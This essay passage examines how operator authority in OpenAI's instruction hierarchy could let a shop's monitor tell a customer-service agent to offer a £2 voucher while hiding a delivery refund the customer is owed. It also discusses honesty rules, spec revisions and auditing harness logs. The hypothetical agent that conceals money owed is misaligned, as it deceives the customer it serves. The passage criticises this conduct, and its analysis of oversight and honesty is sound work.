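Operators, the companies that run agents for other people, are a different problem because they have real authority. In OpenAI's ranking, an operator usually has the developer's role and outranks the user. Suppose the shop also runs an agent for its customers, and its terms promise to refund the delivery charge when a parcel is a week late. A customer asks whether she can have that refund. The agent prepares to say yes, but the monitor blocks the message and returns "Offer a £2 voucher and don't mention refunds."

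The agent has little reason to doubt this correction, which comes from the shop through the shop's own monitor. Because the correction is genuine, none of the marks or codes would flag it. The customer sees only the offer of a voucher. OpenAI notes that users may not know about a developer's messages and may have different goals from the developer.

An operator may legitimately steer an agent to serve the operator's own interests. In another of OpenAI's examples, a store tells its agent to guide customers towards the store's own products without disparaging competitors, and the agent should comply. The voucher is different because it hides money the customer is owed. A ranking of whose instructions take priority would favour the shop in both cases, so distinguishing them requires a rule about honesty that an operator can't override.

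The new edition partly accounts for this problem. Mowshowitz reports that it lists harmful instructions from users or developers separately from manipulation by third parties, and that its five core values include honesty and support for human agency. It also changes the control of side effects from a root rule, which nobody can override, to a user-level rule. Developers as well as users can override user-level rules under the 2025 definitions, so an operator may now have more freedom to tell an agent to accept side effects. Mowshowitz regrets the change but relays another model's assessment that it makes no practical difference.

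OpenAI gives developers wide latitude partly because it expects those who restrict their users too much to lose business. The risk of losing business seems unlikely to protect this customer, who doesn't know she has lost anything. The harness's record would contain the blocked message and the correction, so an auditor could compare them with the shop's terms. But the shop keeps that record, so the auditor would need a right to see it.
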